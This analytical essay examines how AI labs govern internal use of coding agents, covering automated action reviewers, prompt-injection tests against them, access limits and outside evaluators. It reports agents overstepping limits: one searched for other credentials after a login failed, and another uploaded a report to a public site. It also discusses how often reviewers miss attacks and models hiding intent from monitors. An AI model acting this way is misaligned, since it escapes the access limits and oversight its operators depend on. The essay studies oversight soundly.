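The 17% is about 9 actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

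OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of invented cases of overreach. It missed fewer than 1% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out, but about 10% once the test included attacks that deleted or altered data. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. It does not give the number of cases. These results can't be compared with Anthropic's 17% because that figure comes from real sessions.

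Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic made changes in response, which reduced the share of attacks its reviewer missed from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each.

None of those attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so there were almost no successful attacks left for the reviewer to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. These results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies' products, because the attacks were developed against an older Claude model and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. They are better evidence that a reviewer can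 help a model that is vulnerable without one.

Both companies say their reviewers guarantee nothing. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides what it is trying to do.

### Has the new default legalised the old breach?

The old rule required a person to read each action before it ran, but under the new default an agent runs hundreds of actions that no person has read. A critic could fairly say that the companies found people breaking the rule and changed it to allow what they were doing. Like approving every shadow AI tool, this reduces the number of violations to zero even if it makes nobody safer.

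Anthropic replies that a reviewer that misses 17% is a large improvement for users who previously worked in bypass mode, but concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for those who had carefully checked every action. For a whole company, the fair comparison is with its actual mix of these users.

Suppose careful engineers catch 95% of dangerous actions and everyone else catches none (both numbers are invented). A reviewer that catches 83% would catch more than the engineers do overall, unless more than 87% of them are careful. Nothing in the tester experiment or the developer surveys suggests that the share of careful engineers is close to 87%.

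This reply supports offering the reviewer to people who would otherwise bypass the prompts, which is how Anthropic presented auto mode in March. Making it the default needs more support, because a default also switches people who were checking the prompts properly. The experiment with paid testers suggests that the average user does worse than the reviewer, but even so, the best policy would let careful users keep their prompts. Claude Code allows them to switch back.

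Total harm also depends on how much work agents do. If people who click without reading miss 85% of dangerous actions and the reviewer misses 17%, agents would have to attempt five times as many dangerous actions before the harm returned to its old level. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but that doesn't mean it does nine times as much work. Anthropic reports a 25% increase in code changes among business users, which is far below fivefold. That increase could grow as people leave agents running overnight, and a company that measures only the harm per action would not notice the added harm.

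The new default also forbids things the old arrangement allowed in practice. An engineer in bypass mode, or with a rule allowing all Python commands, had almost no protection against an agent publishing internal code. In auto mode the broad rule no longer applies, and the reviewer should block the attempt. So "legalised" describes only part of the change, because the company replaced a rule it couldn't enforce with several narrower ones that software enforces most of the time.

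The objection is strongest for systems where a single mistake can do serious damage. Anthropic still advises people to review changes to such systems themselves, and some customers do. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens".

But this advice also depends on people's attention, and the default settings don't enforce it. Anthropic's own staff evidently ran auto mode in a session that could destroy training jobs on hundreds of chips, though the reviewer caught the commands that time. An administrator who takes the caution seriously would do better to deny the agent such access, or to require a second person's approval on the live system itself.

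### A rule for job applicants

Anthropic had already retreated from a different rule that it could hardly enforce. In early 2025, its job applications told candidates, "please do not use AI assistants during the application process" (404 Media, *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications*). Applicants had to agree to this, although Anthropic encouraged its employees to use AI. The company wanted to assess applicants' own communication skills (Burleigh, 2025, *AI company Anthropic's ironic warning to job candidates*).

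Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which applicants had followed the rule, so honest applicants had to compete with others whose answers Claude had polished. The rule put the most scrupulous applicants at a disadvantage, though Anthropic presumably wants to hire them.

By July Anthropic had changed the rule. In *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), it asks applicants to write a first draft themselves and then lets them use Claude to refine it. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not during live interviews or take-home tests unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

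An interviewer might notice AI use in a live conversation, but the rules on first drafts and take-home tests are about as hard to enforce as the old ban, and no technical control replaced it. The criticism that a lab legalised a breach applies better here than to auto mode, though Anthropic may have decided that polished applications were harmless. Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants people who work well with AI, and it doesn't say how many applicants had ignored the earlier rule.

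### What the companies do not publish

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often its own staff break the rules on agents. "A sizable minority" could mean 10% or 40%. OpenAI has not said how many employees used full access before it required the sandbox, or how many have exceptions now. Anthropic has described its incident log without giving the number of incidents or the period they cover. Its figure that 25% of sessions start in bypass mode is for Claude Code users in general, not just its staff.

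The companies do disclose individual cases. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on a report that Anthropic published in August, lists "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Anthropic also admitted that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. These cases show that staff at a safety-minded lab also let things through without proper checks, but not how often this happens.

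Outside reporting can be less flattering than a company's own posts. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. These complaints were about the company's security in general, so they don't show that its engineers evade the controls on Codex. But they are a reason not to treat a published configuration as a full description of how a company works.

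Both companies also sell these agents, so a post about how safely their own engineers use them is partly an advertisement. Rates of rule-breaking before and after the change would be more persuasive than a description of the settings. OpenAI found the Python rules by looking through its own traffic, so it could presumably count how many people still have such a rule.

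## When does a rule that cannot be enforced still reduce harm?

Governments have been banning things they can't fully police for much longer than AI companies have. Their bans are also easier to study than most workplace rules, because public agencies count deaths, arrests and crashes, and because one state often adopts a ban when its neighbour doesn't. Two American examples are the national ban on alcohol and state bans on texting while driving.

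The best argument for keeping an unenforceable rule is that some people will obey it. If they were doing some of the harm and everyone else carries on as before, total harm falls, and the rule takes very little effort to write. Supporters add that people learn from a rule what others expect of them, which may matter even when nobody is checking. The first argument holds only if the rule passes the break-even test, meaning that the share of use that continues (*v*) multiplied by the relative harm of each continuing use (*r*) is less than 1.

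### Alcohol under Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Nobody kept sales records for illegal alcohol, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) infers consumption from statistics on mortality, mental health and crime, such as deaths from liver cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness. It estimates that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years.

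If *v* was 0.3, the ban would have reduced harm unless each remaining drink did more than 3.3 times as much damage as before. If *v* was 0.6 to 0.7, that limit falls to between 1.4 and 1.7 times.

*r* may well have risen. Smugglers' largest expense was avoiding detection, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that considers Prohibition a failure, and whiskey is easier to hide than beer containing the same amount of alcohol. Beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by only 270%, so the price of spirits relative to beer fell by more than half. Some illegal liquor was also poisonous.

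But the estimates already include part of any rise in *r*, because they are based on deaths from drink, which are themselves a harm. If liquor became more poisonous, deaths would go up without anyone drinking more. Miron and Zwiebel's consumption figure would then be too high, but the deaths would still be a good guide to *v* × *r* for drinkers' health. Deaths from drink leave out other harms, such as killings by gangs that sold alcohol.

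The measures have other faults. The number of arrests also depends on how keen the police are to make them. Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after heavy drinkers stop, but can take years or decades to rise after drinking increases, so they may understate how much drinking recovered in the late 1920s.

It is also hard to know how much people would have drunk without the ban. Miron later became more sceptical, concluding in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggested that demand may not have responded much to price, that the black market may have kept prices fairly low, or that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state prohibitions had little effect on cirrhosis deaths, which had begun to fall before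 1920. A comparison with the "pre-Prohibition level" may therefore credit the constitutional ban with a decline that had started earlier.

Miron and Zwiebel also found that alcohol consumption was almost the same just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition. Perhaps the ban was stopping very few people by then, or perhaps it had changed people's drinking habits, which would support the argument that rules shape norms. The Depression complicates both explanations, since many people had less money to spend on drink.

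My reading of this evidence would be too confident if it put a single number on *v*.

Estimates of how much drinking fell during Prohibition range from more than two-thirds to not at all, depending on the year and the method. The law was probably not as widely ignored as its reputation suggests, at least in the early years, but it is a poor example of lasting success.

### Texting at the wheel

By January 2012, 33 American states had banned texting while driving. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded research body, did one of the first evaluations. According to Claims Journal (2010), the institute compared collision claims before and after bans in California, Louisiana, Minnesota and Washington with claims in nearby states that hadn't changed their laws. Claims rose in all four states with bans, by between 1% in Washington, which could be chance, and about 9% in Minnesota.

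Many drivers had ignored the bans. In a survey, 45% of 18- to 24-year-olds in states with a ban said they texted while driving, compared with 48% in states without one. But Adrian Lund, the institute's president, pointed out that drivers ignoring the bans would explain a lack of change, not an increase. He suggested that drivers were holding their phones lower to keep them out of sight, which took their eyes further from the road for longer.

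This would be a clear case of concealment adding danger. If the survey figures reflect the amount of texting, *v* is 45/48, or 0.94, and the ban backfires once hidden texting is 7% more dangerous than open texting. That seems quite possible, but it seems less likely that hiding phones explains the whole increase in Minnesota. At the time, safety researchers attributed about 25% of crashes to phone use of all kinds. Even if texting had caused all of those, hidden texting would have to be about 1.45 times as dangerous as open texting to raise total claims by 9%. If texting caused 5% of crashes, hidden texting would have to be three times as dangerous.

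Nobody had measured *r*. The institute cited a simulator study in which drivers crashed much less with a display at eye level than with a lower one, but the study did not test hidden phones. The National Safety Council, a non-profit that campaigns against accidents, said it was speculative to suggest that bans had caused crashes. It also objected that police in the four states had not enforced the bans consistently.

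Later studies took enforcement into account. Under a "primary" ban, police can stop a driver just for texting, while under a "secondary" ban they can penalise texting only if they have stopped the driver for something else. *Texting Bans and Fatal Accidents on Roadways* (Abouk and Adams, 2013) looked mainly at fatal crashes involving a single vehicle carrying only the driver, where texting is a likelier cause. Primary bans that covered all drivers reduced these crashes, while secondary bans had at best no effect. The effect of primary bans was strong in the first month, but crashes returned towards normal within about three months (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2013).

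*Impact of texting laws on motor vehicular fatalities in the United States* (Ferdinand, Menachemi and colleagues, 2014) found 3% fewer traffic deaths under primary texting bans on all drivers, and no reduction under secondary bans. *Laws against texting while driving save lives* (Sumners, 2019) reports that a later study led by Ferdinand linked primary bans to an 8% fall in emergency department visits after crashes.

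These reductions are suspiciously large. Reagan, in *Distracted driving*, reports that police linked phones to only about 1% of American road deaths in 2024. He considers this almost certainly an underestimate, because drivers seldom admit to using a phone. Still, a texting ban that cut all road deaths by 3% would have to prevent three times as many deaths as police attribute to phones. The rise in Minnesota is suspicious for the same reason. Other differences between states may be causing changes of several per cent in either direction.

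### What drivers did with their phones

Data from phones avoid part of this problem. Some insurers offer apps that record when a driver moves or touches a phone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used such data to study Arizona's law against holding a phone at the wheel (*Arizona’s ‘no holding’ law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use*, 2025). By 2024, Arizona drivers were spending 26% less time on handheld calls, relative to drivers in Nevada, but they typed and scrolled about as much as before.

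So *v* was about 0.74 for calls and about 1 for typing, possibly because police can see a phone held to the ear more easily than one in the lap. Unfortunately, typing is also more dangerous. Reagan cites studies in which handling a phone made a crash two to six times as likely, while the evidence on talking is mixed.

The wording of a law can also make it easier to enforce. Washington and Oregon banned drivers from holding a phone, even at a red light. California banned "holding and using" one, so a driver could try to argue that they were only holding it. IIHS's *More sweeping cellphone laws reduce crash rates* reports that rear-end crashes fell by 8% in Washington and did not change in California. Rear-end crashes that caused injuries fell by 11% in Washington and 9% in Oregon, according to GHSA's *New Research Encourages States to Adopt Comprehensive Cell Phone Laws*.

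A national study found a similar pattern. Insurance Journal's *Study Finds Hands-Free Cellphone Laws Effective at Preventing Deaths, Injuries* (2021) reports that laws allowing only hands-free phone use were associated with about 140 fewer driver deaths a year across 21 states, while texting-only bans were not associated with any reduction. The researchers suggested that a broad ban is clearer to drivers, who may also find it easier to believe that police can enforce it.

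Iowa's hands-free law, which began with a six-month warning period, provides weaker evidence of the same effect. Cambridge Mobile Telematics' *New data shows reduction in distracted driving* (2026) reports that drivers insured with Nationwide tapped their screens 5.9% less during that period and 13.6% less once police could fully enforce the law. These drivers had chosen to let their insurer track them, and the companies compared their behaviour with their own earlier behaviour instead of with that of drivers in another state. Carscoops (2026) also found that the data left several questions unanswered.

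More enforcement does not always reduce crashes, either. The National Safety Council cited police campaigns in Syracuse and Hartford that measurably reduced texting. The Highway Loss Data Institute later compared collision claims there with those in other counties and found no reduction.

### Why being caught matters more than the penalty

Criminologists have long distinguished the certainty of punishment from its severity. The chance of being caught deters people far more than even a draconian punishment, according to *Five Things About Deterrence*, a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department. The summary draws on the work of the criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose *Deterrence* attributes the effect more precisely to the certainty of apprehension, whatever the severity of the consequences that follow.

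An invented example shows one reason for this. Breaking one rule carries a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine, and breaking another carries a 50% chance of a $200 fine, so the expected fine is $100 per breach for both. Someone who breaks the first rule once a week has about a 60% chance of going 50 weeks without a fine, and will probably conclude that the risk is negligible. Someone who breaks the second rule as often has only a 3% chance of going five weeks without one.

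Severe penalties are also hard to apply when a breach is common, because no manager will dismiss half the team. A large penalty can still help if it falls on someone who can improve detection. The messaging fines, for example, led banks to spend more on monitoring.

Near-certain detection can reduce phone use while driving without any punishment. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* reports a randomized trial of 2,020 insurance customers whose median handheld phone use was 216 seconds per hour of driving. Those who got both a financial incentive and feedback comparing them with other drivers used their phones 15–21% less than the control group. That reduction is at least as large as the change in Iowa, and the trial's design is much stronger, although people who agree to tracking may be unusually willing to change.

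### Do sanctions work at the office?

The evidence on security rules is less clear. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. People who knew about security policies, training and monitoring were less inclined to misuse the systems. But the perceived severity of punishment mattered more than its perceived certainty, the reverse of the usual finding in criminology.

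Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have not settled this question. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) combined 25 studies of factors associated with compliance. On its scale, an effect of up to 0.30 is small and one above 0.50 is large.

| What employees reported | Association with compliance |
|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to complying | 0.57 |
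| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 |
| Belief that others expect them to comply | 0.54 |
| Belief that the organisation would detect a breach | 0.41 |
| Belief that punishment would be severe | 0.11 |

This fits the criminologists' view, but the same researchers, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, later expanded the analysis to 95 papers in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2019). According to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, a table of 53 deterrence studies, the larger analysis found medium effects for both detection and severity. The 2017 analysis may have found a very weak effect for severity because of its small number of studies.

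Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2022), in *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research*, reviewed 67 empirical studies. Sanctions had the expected effect in 39% of them, some of the expected effects in 40% and none in 21%. Most of the studies used surveys, and only one was a field experiment on how punishment affected actual breaches of policy. Employees who say in a survey that they fear punishment and intend to comply may be giving the answers they think their employer wants.

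Two of the 53 studies in the table are directly relevant to unenforceable rules. One found that neither formal penalties nor colleagues' disapproval deterred people from using shadow IT. The other found that penalties had a negligible effect on private internet use at work. Its suggested explanation was that employees did not expect serious consequences for something so common, even if they were caught.

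*The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) studied a real workplace that introduced monitoring. Staff at first spent less time on private internet use, but this effect had gone four months later. They also became less willing to help beyond their job descriptions, and their reduced goodwill towards the organisation persisted.

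Texting bans lost their effect in about three months, and the monitoring within four. People may have reacted to the announcement in both cases, then learned how little happened to those who ignored it. An employer who checks compliance a few weeks after announcing a rule could easily overestimate its lasting effect.

### A rule nobody enforces can still set a norm

In the 2017 meta-analysis, compliance was more strongly linked to people's own norms and their beliefs about what others expected than to punishment, which gives some support to weak rules. If a written rule strengthens those norms, it can work without inspectors.

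An unenforceable rule may be particularly useful to someone who already wants to be careful. Suppose a manager asks a junior engineer to let an agent run unrestricted on a live database. The engineer will find it much easier to say "the policy doesn't allow it" than "I'd rather not." This works even if the security team isn't watching, as long as the manager knows that the rule exists and that ignoring it would look bad.

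A rule can also make one person responsible for checking the agent's work, which may get it checked when everyone would otherwise assume that someone else had done it. This only works if that person has the time and information to check. If an engineer is made responsible for 200 unreadable commands, the rule mostly determines who is blamed when something goes wrong.

The argument is weakest in assuming that writing a rule changes a norm. Cram and colleagues note that attitudes and norms are arguably the hardest things for managers to influence. Employees who already care about security will approve of the rules and follow them, which would produce the same correlations even if the rules did nothing. The broad phone bans are somewhat better evidence, because behaviour changed after the law changed, but those laws were also easier to enforce.

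### Do tolerated breaches spread?

Critics of weak rules reply that people learn from the rules they see others break. If the security team ignores one policy, staff may conclude that the others don't matter either. The critics often cite *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA came to accept a dangerous fault in the space shuttle.

Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to them. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the seals. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and let the flights continue. Later flights caused more damage, but each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, so they gradually accepted more damage. In January 1986, engineers at the company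 that made the boosters warned against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the advice. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She found that the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures, and that they had departed from the design's original assumptions through formal reviews. Her account therefore gives critics of weak rules little evidence that people who ignore one rule come to despise the rest.

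A standard can slip without anyone deciding to lower it. When an engineer approves an agent's commands without reading them, each afternoon without an incident makes the habit seem safer, even if the agent nearly deleted something and nobody noticed.

There is less evidence that contempt spreads from one security rule to another. Siponen and colleagues note that researchers have largely overlooked how the effect of sanctions on one security behaviour carries over to others. Enforcing every rule also has risks, since the monitored employees in Jiang and colleagues' study became less helpful.

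When a rule isn't enforced, people may learn to ignore other requirements too. An employer can reduce that risk by keeping advice separate from requirements, as NIST does with "should" and "shall". For example, a company could write that engineers "should" read routine commands and "must" not give an agent the password to the payments system, and then check only whether they follow the second rule. Engineers would still know that they are expected to read the commands, but those who didn't would not learn from this that they can ignore a "must".

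### How many breaches does it take?

Whether partial compliance is good enough also depends on how the harm arises. Some harms add up across users. Each driver who stops texting removes one source of crashes, whatever other drivers do, so a ban that stops a third of dangerous texting prevents about a third of the crashes that such texting causes. A single breach is enough to cause other harms. If 500 people know a secret and one publishes it, it doesn't help that the other 499 kept it.

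Suppose each of the 500 has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

| Chance that each person breaks the rule | Average number of breaches | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 91.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 5% |

Halving the number of breaches would be an excellent result for a texting ban, but here it lowers the chance of a leak only from 99.3% to 91.8%. To have a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the employer would need to reduce each person's chance of breaking the rule to about 1 in 50,000. No study of a texting ban or a workplace sanction has found a reduction close to that size.

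People also influence each other, so breaches may tend to happen together, for instance when a whole team copies its manager. For the same average number of breaches, this makes it more likely that there are none at all. But the employer would be unwise to rely on this without knowing how the breaches cluster.

Partial compliance is more useful when a breach can cause a disaster but seldom does. Suppose one breach in a thousand destroys a database. Five breaches then create a risk of about 0.5%, and halving the number of breaches cuts the risk to about 0.25%. The risk falls nearly in proportion to the number of breaches because the expected number of disasters is well below one. Partial compliance helps much less when people break the rule so often that at least one disaster is almost certain.

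Even a small organisation can reach that point, because the same person can break a rule many times. If each member of a ten-person team has a 1% chance of a breach every week, there are 520 opportunities for a breach in a year, and only about a 0.5% chance that the year passes without one. An engineer whose agent proposes 200 actions an afternoon has to make 600 decisions in three afternoons.

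## Which limits on agent autonomy can be enforced?

Some limits on an agent don't depend on an engineer making hundreds of good decisions in a row. An agent with no login for the payments system can't move money, however tired the engineer is. A company can try to protect its live systems by restricting what agents can reach, checking afterwards what they did, or telling engineers to watch them carefully. These rules may look equally firm in a policy document, but some are much easier to get around than others.

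| Rule | What backs it up | Who could avoid it | What avoidance looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may not log in to the live database | The agent's account lacks permission | An engineer with wider access | The engineer lends the agent a personal login |
| Agents may connect only to listed sites | A network filter the agent can't change | Whoever edits the list, or an agent that misuses a listed site | Internal code goes to a public page on a permitted site |
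| Two people must approve a change to a live system | The system rejects changes with one approval | A careless colleague, or an administrator with emergency access | The second person approves without looking |
| Staff may use only the company's agent on company code | Logs of agent sessions | An engineer with a private account | Finished code appears with no session behind it |
| Managers may not use agents to rank job applicants | Logs of what people asked for | Any manager | The manager pastes the CVs into a private chatbot |
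| A person must read every action | Attention | Everyone | Nothing unusual: the log shows normal approvals |
| Staff must not rely on the agent | Attention | Everyone | Nothing unusual: the work gets done faster |

### Limits on access

An agent often has the same access as the employee who started it. The NCSC warned that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent can get that access too, so a company has reason to reduce it even if the agent behaves perfectly. The company can give the agent a separate account with fewer permissions. A database will then reject any command the account isn't permitted to run, without anyone having to recognise the command as dangerous.

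Giving an agent a restricted login fails if the agent can reach a more powerful one. One agent in Anthropic's incident log searched for other credentials after a login failed. An engineer in a hurry may also hand one over. A sandbox that hides the engineer's files prevents the search. Logins that expire after an hour help in both cases, because a forgotten copy soon stops working. If an engineer lends the agent a personal login, the database may record one person sending hundreds of commands a minute, which is easy to notice if somebody looks.

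Network limits are less precise. A filter can control which sites an agent connects to, but programmers need access to some sites where anyone can publish. When one of Anthropic's agents failed to upload a report internally, it tried a public code-sharing site instead. To prevent that without blocking ordinary work, the filter has to distinguish the company's own area of the site from everyone else's.

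Requiring two people to approve changes to live systems doesn't ensure that the second person reads the request. It is still more likely to work than a prompt for every action, because the second person might see three requests a week instead of 200 in an afternoon. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 18 plainly worded requests blocked 60% of the actions that went too far. If two people each caught 60% independently, both would miss 16%. They would probably miss more in practice, since people tend to overlook the same things and each may assume that the other has checked.

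Someone also has to be able to change a technical block's settings, so the company still has to trust some people, but fewer of them. If 500 employees each have a 1% chance of breaking a rule, at least one breach is almost certain. If only five administrators can break it, each with the same 1% chance, there is a 95% chance that none of them will.

Boundaries can also have gaps that nobody knows about. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shook the AI field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Limits that apply only to the agents a lab's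 engineers use for daily work would not cover models still in training or testing.

### Limits that somebody has to check

No setting can detect the purpose of a piece of work. For example, the same agent can summarise CVs for a manager who will read every CV and for one who will reject half of them unread. Logs record what a manager asked for, so a rule about purpose can be enforced to the extent that somebody reads the logs and the manager uses the company's agent.

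Reading a random sample is often enough to find out whether a rule works. If an employer checks 300 sessions and finds no breach, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sessions contain one, assuming the checkers can recognise a breach. But showing that breaches occur in fewer than 1 in 50,000 sessions would take about 150,000 sessions without a breach. Sampling therefore works well for checking rules whose occasional breach does little harm, but poorly for protecting a secret. AI models can read far more logs than people can, though they will miss some breaches too. OpenAI's models already read logs when security software raises an alert.

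Work that never enters the logs is a harder problem. A company might notice that an engineer produces far more code than before while hardly using the approved agent, but the engineer may have been more productive that month for other reasons.

### Can a company test attention?

A company can't observe whether an engineer has read a command, but it can test engineers by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that won't run, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Testing 100 engineers once a month would produce 1,200 results a year. If the engineers refuse only 14% of the planted commands, the company knows that requiring them to read commands gives it very little protection.

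These tests measure engineers' attention but don't enforce it. Engineers may learn to recognise the tests, and if missing one affects their pay, they may refuse anything unusual. The results are more useful for judging the rule than individual engineers.

The rule "Do not rely on the agent" is even harder to check, because nobody has defined how much reliance is too much. The company can usually replace it with a rule requiring an action that leaves a record. For example, before adding the agent's code to a product, an engineer might have to run tests that the agent did not write. An engineer can still do this thoughtlessly, but the tests will catch some faults.

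### When engineers break the rule

OpenAI found that many engineers had written a rule letting their agent run any Python command outside the sandbox. A lab in this position can repeal its ban on such broad rules, redesign the engineers' tools so that the rules are no longer needed, or enforce the ban.

Repealing a rule makes sense when another control already limits the damage, as version control does for edits to a project's files. It would be a bad choice for the Python rule, because no other control limits the damage there.

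To redesign the tools, the lab needs to know why people wrote the broad rule. Perhaps their tests need one network connection that the sandbox blocks. The lab could allow that connection, or approve just the test command in advance. It can then use managed settings to reject the broad rule with much less resistance from users.

Blocking the broad rule is less likely to backfire if the lab fixes the tests first. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 engineers have the rule. If the lab blocks it without offering a replacement, 80 of them move the work to private laptops. Since 40% of the use continues, the ban backfires if each hidden use is more than 2.5 times as harmful as before. If the lab fixes the tests before blocking the rule, only 10 engineers move to private laptops. Then 5% of the use continues, and the ban backfires only if each hidden use is more than 20 times as harmful as before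 (ignoring any harm that the new arrangement still allows).

Some engineers will have a good reason to need more access temporarily. A lab can grant an exception for a named task and machine, with logging, and have it expire automatically. If it grants 50 permanent exceptions a year and nobody reviews them, it will have 150 after three years. If each lasts 30 days, about four will be active at any time. But people can renew exceptions as thoughtlessly as they approve commands, so if the same team makes the same request every month, that is a reason to change the rule.

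The lab will also depend on engineers to report what its logs miss. The NCSC's advice not to reprimand staff for shadow IT applies well here, because someone who has lent an agent a password should tell the security team within minutes, without spending a week deciding whether to confess. A promise not to punish could make people careless if it covered everything, but it can exclude deliberate harm and attempts to hide a breach while still covering an engineer who took a shortcut and then reported it.

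The lab should decide in advance what breach rate would make it change its approach. It should also measure the rate again several months later, because the early effects of texting bans and workplace monitoring soon faded. If the lab won't pay for any measurement, it would be more honest to describe the rule as advice.

### What California asks about internal use

A lab that measures its own breach rate may prefer not to disclose it. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires some disclosure to the state about what happens inside labs. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, large frontier developers must publish a framework describing their approach to safety, including how they address the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

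These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, described as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

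Developers must separately report critical safety incidents. These include loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury, and a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Neither an engineer who approves commands without reading them nor an agent that deletes a database by mistake would normally trigger any of this. That is reasonable in a law about catastrophes, but it means the state may hear little about the habits that make a serious accident more likely.

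SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This makes a lab's promises more credible, but it also gives the lab a reason to promise less. A lab that wrote "a person reviews every agent action" would be committing itself to something it can't ensure, so its lawyers would probably prefer "appropriate human oversight". Meyer and Rowan described organisations protecting themselves with vague goals in much the same way. "No agent account can read the full model weights" would be a better promise, because the lab can keep it and an outsider can check it. (A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.)

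### Outside assessors with staff-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research had argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether it monitors every place where it runs agents. Evaluators who can only test the model can't check those procedures.

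Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It began in October with a team of six. METR's staff have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified.

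Anthropic compares this arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation.

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

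Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Replying for the company, White (2026) wrote that the omitted material could help other AI developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) answered the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's distinction seems right, although the committee would also have to keep the document from leaking.

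OpenAI's programme is more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in December. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the work.

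Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether models try to subvert the company's controls during internal use. But if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody in the programme had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees.

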